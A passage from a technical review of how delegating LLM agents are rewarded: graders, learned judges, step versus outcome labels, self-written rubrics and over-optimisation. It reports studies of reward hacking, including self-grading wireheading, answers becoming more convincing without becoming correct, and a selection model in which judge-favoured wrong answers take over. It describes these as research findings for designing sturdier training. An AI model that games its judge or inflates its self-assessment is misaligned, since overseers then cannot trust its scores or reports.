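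The grader misses B's error because B accurately reported a source that was wrong. To catch the error, the grader would have to look up a second source, as the main agent did in run 1, and that would make each grading much more work. In this example, B's sub-task happens to have the same answer as the root question, so a grader that had the root's reference answer could reject B's report without a second source. The reference answer wouldn't help with the other three reports, and it might lead the grader to score them on how useful they were to the root question.

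D's 0 is correct, but if no fleet list survives, the parent's request is at fault. The flag can't mark a sub-task as impossible, and the OSWorld-Pro results suggest that a grader often wouldn't recognise one that is. With $\lambda = 0.4$, these four verdicts would give the main agent 1.3 in run 1 and 0.3 in run 2, while an exact verifier would give 1.2 and 0.2. The extra 0.1 rewards the main agent for delegating to B, whose report caused the wrong answer in run 2.

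## Training a judge on labelled work

Developers train a learned judge, also called a reward model, on pieces of work with labels such as "correct" or "better than this other version", whereas an LLM grader works from instructions alone. Producing the labels takes money or computation up front. Scoring then takes little computation, because the judge can be a small model that reads the work once and outputs a number without writing out reasons.

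### From labels to a score

Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single number. The input is a task and a piece of work. For yes/no labels, let $y$ be 1 if the work is good and 0 if it is bad, and let $r$ be the judge's score, between 0 and 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L=-\left[y\log r+(1-y)\log(1-r)\right]$$

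If the work is good, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. If the judge cannot tell certain reports apart and 70% of them are correct, its average loss on them is lowest when it gives them all a score of $r = 0.7$. The score is therefore an estimate of the probability that the work is good, based on the mix of work in the training data.

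A summary is seldom simply right or wrong, so labellers often compare two versions instead. The judge gives each version a score $R$, which can be any number, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference into a probability that a labeller prefers the first:

$$P(\text{1 preferred to 2})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

If two versions score 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the labeller chooses the first is 73%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's actual choice.

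Only differences between scores matter here, and labellers normally compare answers to the same task, so the data don't determine whether answers to one sub-task should score higher than answers to another. An offset shared by all answers to a sub-task leaves the child's average update unchanged, as with the lenient judge earlier. But under RAO's delegation bonus, it would reward parents for writing sub-tasks with high offsets. The designer would also have to convert the scores to a 0-to-1 range.

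In policy training, the judge's score replaces the success signal $s_v$. Many experiments test judges in an easier way, called best-of-N, in which the policy produces N attempts and the judge picks one. This shows whether the judge can recognise good work, but the policy cannot adapt to the judge.

An outcome reward model scores the finished answer, while a process reward model scores each step and is trained on a loss that sums the cross-entropy over the steps. To score a whole solution, developers multiply the step scores or take the lowest. For steps scored 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, the product is about 0.51 and the lowest score is 0.6. In a delegation tree, a sub-agent's report is both a finished answer to the sub-task and a step in the root task, so either an outcome label or a step label could apply to it.

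### A judge for every node of a book

Researchers used learned judges to score the nodes of a task tree some years before agents began to delegate. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 models to summarise whole novels. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, which gives about 200 passages for an average book. The model summarises each passage, then summarises groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeats this until one summary covers the book. The same policy writes the summaries at every level.

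To collect labels, the researchers chose a node, had the policy write two summaries of that node's input, and asked a labeller which was better. They trained a reward model on these choices, trained the policy on the reward model's scores, and repeated the cycle. The reward for each node's summary was based only on that summary's own score.

Labellers compared each summary only with the text that the node had received, not with the part of the book it came from, which made labelling practical. A labeller needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one node's task. Each comparison at the lowest level took about 1.8 minutes when a labeller compared three summaries of the same passage.

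It also let mistakes through. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The model had only the passage and called it a marriage proposal. A labeller who has only the passage may miss the mistake, and a labeller one level up has only the summary, so the error can reach the top of the tree.

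Whole-book summaries got much lower ratings than the summaries at any single level, as expected if errors accumulate. The best 175-billion-parameter model scored 6 out of 7 on just over 5% of its summaries, but its average was far below that of human writers. It did clearly better than a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

Training on the whole tree did no better than training on a small part of it (the first 10 to 13 passages and the node above them), and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues could not explain the drop, but they found that labellers agreed less often when a node's input summaries were incoherent, which makes labels higher in the tree less reliable.

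This tree was easier to judge than one that RAO produces. A program created all the sub-tasks, and each was to summarise some text, so a single judge trained on summaries could cover them all.

### Step labels against outcome labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) directly compared labels for steps with labels for final answers, using a 70-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program could label the final answers. To label the steps, annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

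They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among right answers, how often a person found at least one wrong step.

| Training | How the answer was chosen from 96 attempts | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer checks | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final-answer checks | Outcome judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
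| Outcome judge's scores | Outcome judge | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then outcome judge's scores | Outcome judge | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then step judge's scores | Step judge | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Nearly a fifth of the right answers in the first row had wrong reasoning. One solution reached the correct number of face masks by stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures in the last column are rough, because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

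Surprisingly, the outcome judge's scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time, although it was never given step labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the judge than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In delegated research, a main agent can recover from a bad report, so training a judge on root outcomes would be less effective at teaching it to recognise bad reports.

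In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more step labels and used harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. A GPT-4-based judge trained on these labels picked a correct answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. An outcome judge did only slightly better than a majority vote.

Those two judges had different training data, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, in which the large step judge replaced human labellers. When trained on the same solutions, judges given step labels did better than judges given outcome labels at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues think the earlier study found similar final-answer errors because it had few step labels, and a few step labels train a judge about as well as many outcome labels. They did not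 train a policy on their judge's scores, so their result only covers choosing among solutions.

They also saved effort by showing labellers mostly solutions that the current judge scored highly but that had a wrong final answer. Each of these contained a mistake the judge had missed. In the small-scale tests, this selection made labels about 2.6 times as useful. It requires a way to find highly rated work that is wrong, which a sub-task without an answer key doesn't provide.

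### Labels from continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, produced step labels without people. Starting from each step of a solution, a model called the completer writes several continuations, and a program checks their final answers. If $c$ of $N$ continuations are right, the label is

$$y_{\text{soft}}=\frac{c}{N},\qquad y_{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } c=0\end{cases}$$

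The researchers labelled about 440,000 solutions, using eight continuations per step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by reinforcement learning, with a reward from the judge after every step. The model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. With an outcome judge instead, the model reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

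These labels measure the chance of eventual success, which can differ a great deal from whether the step was right. The table below shows what the labels would be with eight continuations from each point. The first three rows use the main agent's success rates from the ferry example. The fourth is for a much harder root question, on which the main agent succeeds only 5% of the time even after a correct report.

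| Sub-agent's report | Did its sub-task | Average soft label | Chance of a hard label of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right yard | Yes | 0.95 | Over 99.9% |
| Admission of failure | No | 0.80 | Over 99.9% |
| Wrong yard, stated with confidence | No | 0.50 | 99.6% |
| Correct report, much harder question | Yes | 0.05 | 34% |

The hard label accepts nearly everything on the easier question, because one lucky recovery in eight is enough. The soft label ranks the three ferry reports sensibly but gives the correct report on the hard question a tenth of the score of the wrong yard. C's passenger count would get the same label whether it was right or wrong. (Subtracting the average success rate of fresh reports would turn the soft label into an estimate of the retention contribution. The difference here is that a trained judge can score new reports without running more continuations.)

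Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that the hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations. Accuracy fell with more continuations, because a wrong step then had more chances to lead to the correct answer. GSM8K is easy, and *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also tested judges on harder problems. The judges had to find the first error in a flawed solution and accept a solution without errors. F1 combines the success rates on these two tasks, and the last column gives the average F1 over four sets of problems.

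| Source of labels | Labelled examples | School problems: errors found / correct accepted | Olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH): errors found / correct accepted | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 62% / 91% | 12% / 54% | 40.1 |
| A language model's verdicts | 860,000 | 44% / 99% | 22% / 95% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 53% / 95% | 30% / 86% | 56.5 |

The judge trained on continuations was the best on school problems, but it rejected nearly half of the correct solutions in the hardest set. This would be expected from the last row of the ferry table, since the completer often fails on a hard problem even when it starts from a correct step.

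In a best-of-8 test, the order reversed. The judge trained on continuations averaged 65.9%, the one trained on a language model's verdicts 65.3% and the one trained on human labels 64.9%. A majority vote beat all three with 66.2%. Best-of-N gives full credit for a right answer reached by wrong steps, so it favours judges that overlook such steps. Choosing a judge on this test would mislead a designer who wants to know whether each sub-agent did its job.

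Zhang and colleagues improved their labels by keeping an example only if the continuations and a language model agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data, and a judge trained on the rest did about as well as one trained on the full set with the language model's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter judge, trained on a larger filtered set, reached an F1 of 73.5, and a 72-billion version reached 78.3. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model not trained specifically for this task, scored 87.9. So even in early 2025, low running cost was a stronger reason to use a trained judge than accuracy.

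### Judges for tool-using agents and teams

Continuations take a lot of computation when each step is an action in a long agent task. Zhang's survey of credit assignment cites a coding set-up in which an attempt averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Running eight continuations from every turn, each about half an attempt long on average, would take as much computation as about 250 more attempts. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls this kind of labelling unreliable, and infeasible for complex, long tasks.

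Several projects therefore look for labels that are easier to obtain. When continuations take too much compute, *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes asking an LLM grader to label partial work, though these labels are noisier. When the work has no clear steps, it uses a pairwise judge, trained on complete responses, to compare unfinished ones. *SPRM* (2026) estimates each step's marginal contribution from attempts labelled only by outcome.

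*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict on each step and on the outcome. Training rewards only the outcome verdict. As with the outcome judge that Uesato and colleagues trained, the step verdicts should improve only if following the steps helps the judge predict the outcome.

Human labels are much scarcer for agents' actions than for mathematics. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), designed to test judges, contains 8,509 labelled actions from 1,000 attempts at tasks such as deep research and multi-turn tool use. It is about a hundredth the size of PRM800K.

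Scoring individual actions can help a team of agents. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) fine-tuned several agents together, using an AI model's feedback on each action. Accuracy on unseen problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, rose by 5.0 to 17.5 percentage points, and success on data-analysis tasks rose by 16.7 points. Because the scores were AI feedback, these gains support judging each action but don't show that training a special judge would help.

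Sub-agents can also supply the labels. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a sub-agent that gets stuck can pause and ask the main agent to change its assignment or tools. A model then judges whether the main agent's decision caused the trouble. If so, the model writes advice, and training moves the main agent towards the choice it would have made with that advice.

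This method addresses unclear instructions from the parent, which a judge of the sub-agent's work cannot correct. For example, a sub-agent told to "find out where the ferry was built" could ask whether the parent wants the city or the yard, and the parent would learn to be clearer. With a small model as the main agent, success was on average 10% higher than with other training methods, though part of that gain may come from changing assignments during the task.

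A more cautious approach uses the judge only to allocate computation. In *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026), step scores determine which attempts to extend, and the reward comes from the final outcome. A mistaken score can waste an attempt, but it doesn't directly reward bad work.

How well a judge transfers to new kinds of sub-task is less clear. Lightman and colleagues tested their step judge, trained on competition mathematics, on 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and mathematics. It picked the right answer to 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for the outcome judge and 61.3% for a majority vote, but these questions still have definite answers and worked solutions. For tool-using agents, *ToolPRMBench* (2026) reports that larger and generally stronger models judge better, but that size and general ability are not enough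 without specialised training.

A policy that delegates can create a kind of sub-task that no labeller has seen. A judge trained on lookups such as "find the ferry's name" may not be much help in deciding whether two sources describe the same captain. Giving the judge written criteria for each sub-task could help, and an agent can be trained to write them. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) see a trend towards rewards with several tiers, because the more reliable sources of reward are harder to scale.

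### Why a judge goes out of date

A judge learns which features of an earlier policy's work predicted success. Suppose an early policy cites a ship register only when it has found the ship there, and 90% of its reports that cite one are right. The judge learns to score those reports 0.9. If a later policy cites a register in almost every report and only 60% of those reports are right, the judge will still score them 0.9.

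Labels from continuations can also become outdated even if the reports don't change. If the main agent learns to check what it receives, its success rate after the wrong report about the yard might rise from 50% to 85%. The old label of 0.5 would then understate the chance of success, while a label that records whether the report named the right yard would still be correct.

Wang, Li and colleagues compared a judge with a majority vote at picking a policy's best answer, before and after training the policy on the judge's scores. On 500 MATH problems, the judge's choice from 256 attempts was right 37.3% of the time before training, compared with 35.1% for the majority vote. After training, the judge's choice was right 41.1% of the time and the majority vote 42.3%. On GSM8K, the judge's lead over the majority vote shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. They conclude that the original judge was too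 weak for the improved policy.

A judge can be less accurate when the solutions it scores come from a different model than its training data did, even before it is used to train a policy. On MATH, the same researchers' judge beat one trained on PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4, when both chose among solutions from smaller open models. They attribute this partly to differences between GPT-4's solutions and those of the smaller models, but their dataset was also four times as large.

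The obvious way to update an outdated judge is to label some of the current policy's work and retrain the judge. Wu and colleagues did this for book summaries, collecting new comparisons on their best current policy and keeping the earlier comparisons. In a tree of sub-tasks, retraining the lower nodes changes what the higher nodes receive, which can also make a judge of the higher nodes' work outdated. Wu and colleagues found that more training on the lower nodes generally improved ratings one level up, but they did not test the effect of using an old judge.

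Direct tests of retraining the judge have been less encouraging than the argument for it. Uesato and colleagues retrained the judge after every round for policies that started from a few examples, but kept it fixed for policies that started from human solutions, because retraining had made no significant difference in early experiments. Those runs had only five rounds, and each round started again from the same weights, so the policy may not have changed enough to make the judge outdated.

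Lightman and colleagues retrained their large judge between ten rounds of labelling but lacked the resources to measure the effect. In a small-scale experiment, they repeatedly retrained a judge to choose better solutions for labelling, but the process was unstable and the resulting judges were no better.

Some newer methods update the judge throughout training. One is iStar, which *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* lists among methods that learn step rewards while the agent trains. *StepWiser* (2025) notes that judges which learn from sparse signals are easy to train this way. Root outcomes arrive with every batch, so they can supply fresh labels without extra labelling work, although they measure success on the root task rather than the sub-task. Human labels can measure the sub-task itself, but at 1.8 minutes per comparison, 10,000 new comparisons would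 take 300 hours. An agent's transcript also usually takes longer to read than a 600-token passage.

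## Rubrics the agent writes for its own sub-tasks

A fixed judge goes out of date as the policy changes. SERA, which Lyu and colleagues built on RAO, uses the policy itself as the judge, so the two change together. When an agent delegates a sub-task, it also writes a rubric of weighted criteria, and the same model later scores the result against that rubric.

### From criteria to a score

The parent writes the rubric before the child starts, knowing only what it knows when it delegates. SERA then freezes the text, so nobody can adjust the criteria to fit the work. After the child finishes, a separate call to the same policy reads the child's trajectory and the final state of the environment. It decides whether the child completed the sub-task and scores each criterion between 0 and 1. The success signal is

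$$s_v=g_v\sum_j w_{v,j}\,c_{v,j}$$

where $c_{v,j}$ is the score on criterion $j$ and $w_{v,j}$ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. The gate $g_v$ is 1 if the child completed the sub-task and 0 if it didn't, for example because it ran out of steps, so unfinished work earns nothing.

Suppose the main agent in the ferry example writes three criteria for the sub-task of finding the yard. A correct report and B's wrong one might score as follows.

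| Criterion | Weight | Correct report | B's wrong report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names one specific yard | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites a page about this ferry | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Confirms the yard in a second source | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Success signal | | 0.7 | 0.6 |

An honest admission of failure would not pass the gate and would score 0, so this rubric still favours B's confident mistake over honesty.

The root agent's reward is the checked outcome of the root task, and every other agent's reward is its own rubric score. There is no delegation bonus, so a parent gains nothing directly by giving its children easy criteria. As in RAO, the baseline is the average root outcome of the other trees. If half of those trees succeeded, a child that scores 0.7 has an advantage of +0.2, even if its own tree failed.

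Freezing the rubric also limits the harm from a generous rubric, because extra points given to every attempt don't change the child's average update. But with the gate, only attempts that pass it get the extra points, so a generous rubric still pushes the child towards passing.

### Training the criteria to separate good work from bad

An untrained policy may write criteria that good and bad work satisfy about equally, as in the table. Lyu and colleagues therefore train rubric writing as a separate skill. At a point where an agent delegates, the training program copies the state of the environment and runs the same sub-task eight times. An exact verifier or an outside judge labels each run a success or a failure, and the policy scores all eight against the one frozen rubric. The program then compares each success with each failure:

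$$L=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\max\left(0,\;\delta-s_i+s_j\right)$$

$P$ is the set of pairs in which run $i$ succeeded and run $j$ failed, and $\delta$ is the margin by which the success should outscore the failure. With a margin of 0.2, a success scored 0.7 and a failure scored 0.6 give a loss of 0.2 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.1, because the success scores higher, but by less than the margin. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.3.

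The reward for writing the rubric is the negative of this loss, and it trains only the words of the rubric. Suppose the parent replaces the third criterion with "cites a ship register or the yard's own records". If the correct report cites a register and B's cites an enthusiast's website, the correct report scores 1.0, B's scores 0.6, and the loss is zero.

Runs are compared only with other runs of the same sub-task, so the rubric's scores don't have to be comparable across sub-tasks. But a group provides no training signal when all eight runs have the same label. If the policy solves a sub-task 5% of the time, all eight runs fail in about two-thirds of groups, so rubric writing gets the least training on the hardest sub-tasks.

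Of every 20 updates, 16 train the policy to carry out tasks, two train it to write rubrics, and two use a separate leaf-coverage reward to train it to choose sub-tasks.

### Why the root outcome doesn't reward the writer

Rewarding rubric writing with the root outcome would require no extra runs or labels. Lyu and colleagues reject this because the same weights write the rubrics and do the work. They argue that the two skills could adapt to each other, so that rubric scores rise while the quality of the work stays the same.

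The argument leaves out a step. A program checks the root outcome, so the policy can't raise it by writing easy criteria, but the policy wouldn't lose reward for writing them either. It scores a child after the child's work is done, so a lax rubric and a strict one could appear in equally successful trees and earn the same reward. The child would then learn to satisfy whatever criteria the policy wrote. This is a sensible reason for caution, but the ablations don't include a version trained this way.

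### What training the rubrics added

Lyu and colleagues tested SERA on TextWorld-Sync, the cooking game with a shared kitchen, and on the crafting game TextCraft-Synth. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of root-task success over three seeds. A program checked these results in both games.

| Signal for sub-tasks | TextWorld-Sync | TextCraft-Synth |
|---|---|---|
| RAO, with an outside pass-or-fail check | 51.9% ± 1.4 | 68.9% ± 0.8 |
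| The policy's rubrics, without rubric training | 51.1% ± 0.2 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| The policy's rubrics, with rubric training | 60.3% ± 1.2 | 74.8% ± 1.4 |
| Full SERA, which adds the leaf-coverage reward | 65.1% ± 3.5 | 74.3% ± 0.9 |

On TextWorld-Sync, replacing pass-or-fail verdicts with untrained rubric scores made little difference, and training the rubrics added 9 points. Most of that gain came from the second-hardest group of tasks, where success rose from 15% to 46%. On the hardest group, success fell from 9% to 5%, and only full SERA did well, at 23%.

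No program can check a sub-task in TextWorld-Sync, so the "verified" outcomes there are labels from an LLM judge. RAO used such labels directly as rewards. The judge's labels therefore worked better for training the rubrics than for training the agents directly, though SERA also ran many extra attempts to collect these labels.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the gains to the shared weights, arguing that learning to judge sub-tasks makes the policy better at solving them. One of their controls is evidence against this explanation. When they added rubric training to RAO but kept its pass-or-fail rewards, success on TextWorld-Sync fell from 51.9% to 45.6%, although success on TextCraft-Synth rose from 68.9% to 72.5%. So on TextWorld-Sync, where rubric training helped most, the policy benefited only when it also learned from the rubric scores.

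The TextCraft-Synth results are also odd because the policy's untrained rubrics did better than RAO's sub-task rewards, which came from an exact verifier there. The finer scale of the rubric scores may explain this. Partial credit for unfinished work shouldn't be the reason, because the gate is meant to prevent it.

In the same game, agents reached 73.1% ± 1.1 when a frontier model, Moonshot's Kimi, both wrote and applied the rubrics, compared with 74.8% ± 1.4 with the policy's trained self-scoring. With three seeds each, that gap is less than two standard errors. The policy's rubrics were also trained with exact labels from the game's verifier, and Kimi's were not, so the result doesn't show that a 4-billion-parameter model judges better than Kimi. The evidence is clearer that criteria should fit the sub-task. Agents reached 67.8% with one general rubric for every sub-task and 72.3% with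 untrained rubrics written afresh for each one.

### Why spreading the scores backfired

A rubric that gives every attempt the same score provides no training signal. But when Lyu and colleagues supplemented the ranking objective with a reward for spreading out the scores, success on TextCraft-Synth fell from 74.8% to 65.8%, well below the result with no rubric training.

Suppose two runs succeed and two fail. If a rubric scores the successes 0.9 and the failures 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.4, and it is also 0.4 for a rubric that reverses these scores. A reward for spread is therefore the same for both rubrics, while the ranking loss is 0 for the first and 1.0 for the second. Spread can be high even when all four runs fail, if the rubric rewards something irrelevant such as length, and the policy then learns to write longer reports.

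The idea of rewarding spread came from *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a rubric writer alongside a policy that answers medical questions. Removing the reward for spread made the policy worse. But the rubric writer also earned reward for agreeing with reference rubrics and for criteria that led to better revisions, and an outside model, DeepSeek-V3.2, applied the criteria. Those parts of the method push the rubrics to score better answers higher, not just to spread the scores.

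Ding and colleagues also tested their method without the reference rubrics. This version raised the share of available points on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, from 22% to 34%, close to the full method's 37%. But scores fell from 56% to 42% on a second medical benchmark and from 48% to 34% on FollowBench, which tests instruction following. The full method avoided these falls. Training on fixed reference rubrics caused similar ones, however, so the missing references can't be the whole explanation, and each experiment ran only once.

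### Other ways to tie rubrics to results

SERA is one of several methods from 2026 that train rubrics along with the policy. They differ in who applies the criteria and what stops the criteria from drifting.

The closest method is RLCER, from *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026). One model solves mathematics problems and writes criteria for its own reasoning, and a separate frozen model applies them. A criterion counts only if some attempts at the problem meet it and others don't, and if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with a correct final answer. The model's reward for writing criteria is the share of them that count.

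This reward uses the final outcome to train rubric writing, but more safely than the method Lyu and colleagues reject. A criterion earns the reward only if it separates right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem, so a successful attempt alone is not enough. With the reward, the criteria became harder to satisfy over time and tracked correct answers more closely; when Sheng and colleagues removed it, the criteria became easier to satisfy. For an 8-billion-parameter model, RLCER improved on outcome-only training by 0.8 to 2.7 points on three mathematics benchmarks.

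*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to write and apply criteria for each step of a search agent. The step scores in an attempt must add up to its outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, but they can be divided in different ways. In a successful four-step attempt, each step could score 0.25, or the last step could score 1 and the others 0. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two searches, the agent answered 42.8% correctly, compared with 41.0% for the best rival and 39.8% for a version that predicted scores without writing criteria.

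*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) has a research agent write rubrics to plan its searches and check its draft. An outside judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compares several attempts at the question and writes separate scoring criteria for each stage of the work. The judge doesn't score the work against the agent's rubrics, but they still have some influence because it can refer to them when it writes its own. Reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's average on four benchmarks of long research reports from 49.2 to 55.5. RubricEM's tasks are much closer to open-ended research than SERA's games are, but it keeps the outside judge that SERA tries to use less.

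| Method | Who writes the scoring criteria | Who applies them | What they are tied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERA, Lyu and colleagues | The policy | The policy | Labelled runs of the same sub-task |
| RLCER, Sheng and colleagues | The policy | A frozen model | Correct final answers to the same problem |
| EvoRubrics, Ding and colleagues | A second adapter on the policy's base model | An outside model | Reference rubrics |
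| ARCO, Tian and colleagues | A separate model | The same separate model | The outcome of each attempt |
| RubricEM, Li and colleagues | An outside judge | The outside judge | Comparisons between attempts |

*EvoLM* (2026) alternates between training the rubric writer and training the policy, without outside labels. *EvoRubric* (2026) keeps a permanent set of base rubrics and has the policy add criteria, with feedback on whether they are valid and consistent with one another. The newest method, *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), reports a higher average score across eight benchmarks than RLCER or EvoLM. Unlike SERA, none of these methods scores sub-tasks that agents invent for one another.

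### Fewer judge calls, more training time

On TextWorld-Sync, SERA made 35,800 judge calls, about a quarter as many as RAO, and its judge read 125 million tokens, about a fifth as many. The extra runs and the policy's own scoring added about 11 hours of training on 16 GPUs, or 178 GPU-hours. At the prices used earlier, SERA would save about \$120 on judging with the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, which is less than the extra GPU time would cost even at \$1 per GPU-hour. With the most expensive model, it would save about \$2,300 and would probably be cheaper overall.

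After training, the agent can also use its rubrics to choose between attempts at a sub-task. When it tried each sub-task twice and kept the result its rubric scored higher, success on TextWorld-Sync rose from 65.1% to 67.5%, though the 65.1% figure varied by 3.5 points between seeds. The same method didn't help the untrained base model.

### Can the policy grade itself?

The obvious objection is that an agent that grades itself will learn to grade generously. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested the simplest case, in which two small models did a task, graded their own work and received that grade as the reward. On summarisation, Llama-3.1-8B's grades rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. When the model still graded itself but the reward came from an outside measure, its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55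 instead of 0.92. So the model was already overconfident, and rewarding it for high grades made this much worse.

In SERA, the scoring call receives no gradient, so training never directly rewards the policy for writing a high score. But the scorer shares its weights with the agent, so every update to the agent also changes the scorer, and no part of the method trains the scorer to stay accurate.

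Even a fixed scorer can be misled. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer school mathematics problems with little room to reason, judge its own answers, and train on the verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The original, untrained judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers after training, up from 65% before, which means that the answers themselves had become more convincing. Rewarding correct answers instead produced no such inflation. When the model could reason at length and was usually right, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller.

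Lyu and colleagues reply that labelled outcomes correct the rubrics. If the policy starts to produce convincing failures, some will turn up among the eight runs, the labels will mark them as failures, and training will favour criteria that score them lower. The root-task results support this. A program checked them, so generous self-grading can't explain the rise from 51.9% to 65.1%.

The anchor constrains only part of the system, however. The ranking loss depends on differences between scores, so it doesn't change if the scorer raises every score by the same amount. Rubric training teaches the policy which requirements to set, but not how to check whether a report meets them. Root-task success also doesn't directly show how accurate the sub-task scores were. TextCraft-Synth's exact verifier could measure their error rates at the start and end of training.

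An LLM judge is also a less reliable check than a program. Zhou found that the convincing wrong answers fooled judges from other model families too. A panel of judges from three families accepted 55% of them even when all three had to agree. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging cut false acceptances from 72% to about 1%. That works for school mathematics, which the judge can solve by itself, but in research the judge would have to do the sub-task again.

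Lyu and colleagues tested one model, with 4 billion parameters, in two synthetic games where the scorer can read the final state of the world. If an item has been built, the inventory lists it. A research sub-agent leaves only a report and the pages it read. If the labelling judge accepts the enthusiast's website as evidence, it will mark both the correct report and B's wrong one as successes. The pair then drops out of the ranking loss, and the policy never learns to require a ship register.

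## What happens when a policy is trained against a judge

A policy can learn to trigger a judge's systematic errors, such as trusting the enthusiast's website, but not its random ones. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore affect training very differently.

When training raises a judge's scores without raising true success, the policy is exploiting the judge. Some experiments have found that policies learn well from quite inaccurate judges, while others have found that policies exploit fairly accurate ones. All of these experiments trained single agents, mostly on questions with known answers, so the researchers could check the judge.

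### Why some errors cancel and others grow

Rad and colleagues model training as natural selection among types of answer. A type becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all answers, and rarer if it is below. If the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and accepts every type of wrong answer equally often, correct answers eventually take over, and a noisier judge only slows this down.

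The result changes if the judge favours one kind of wrong answer. Suppose half of the policy's answers are correct and the judge accepts 90% of those. Another 49% are ordinary wrong answers, which it accepts 20% of the time. The last 1% are wrong in a way that the judge accepts 95% of the time. The overall false-acceptance rate is 21.5%, so the judge looks good before training. In a simple version of the selection model, the share of each kind of answer at time $t$ is

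$$x_i(t)=\frac{x_i(0)\,e^{f_i t}}{\sum_j x_j(0)\,e^{f_j t}}$$

where $x_i(0)$ is its starting share and $f_i$ is the rate at which the judge accepts it. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Training time | Correct | Ordinary wrong answers | Favoured wrong answers | Judge's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 56% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.1% | 3% | 90% |
| 40 | 87% | 0% | 13% | 91% |
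| 80 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 93% |
| 120 | 11% | 0% | 89% | 94% |

Accuracy almost doubles and then collapses, while the judge's acceptance rate keeps rising. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. The judge would seem good enough to someone who stopped at time 10, but useless to someone who stopped at time 120.

Even rare systematic errors in the judge should do a lot of harm once the policy has trained long enough to learn to exploit them, while random errors should do little harm even when they are common.

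### Verdicts reversed at random

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues tested random errors on coding problems. Each problem had three unit tests, which gave a nearly exact score that the researchers then corrupted. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed every verdict on a group of attempts at the same problem. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with correct verdicts scored 0.890 late in training. The score fell by an average of less than 1 point (0.01) with up to 20% of groups reversed, and by about 2 points with 30% reversed. These drops are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The score dropped substantially when 40% or more of groups were reversed.

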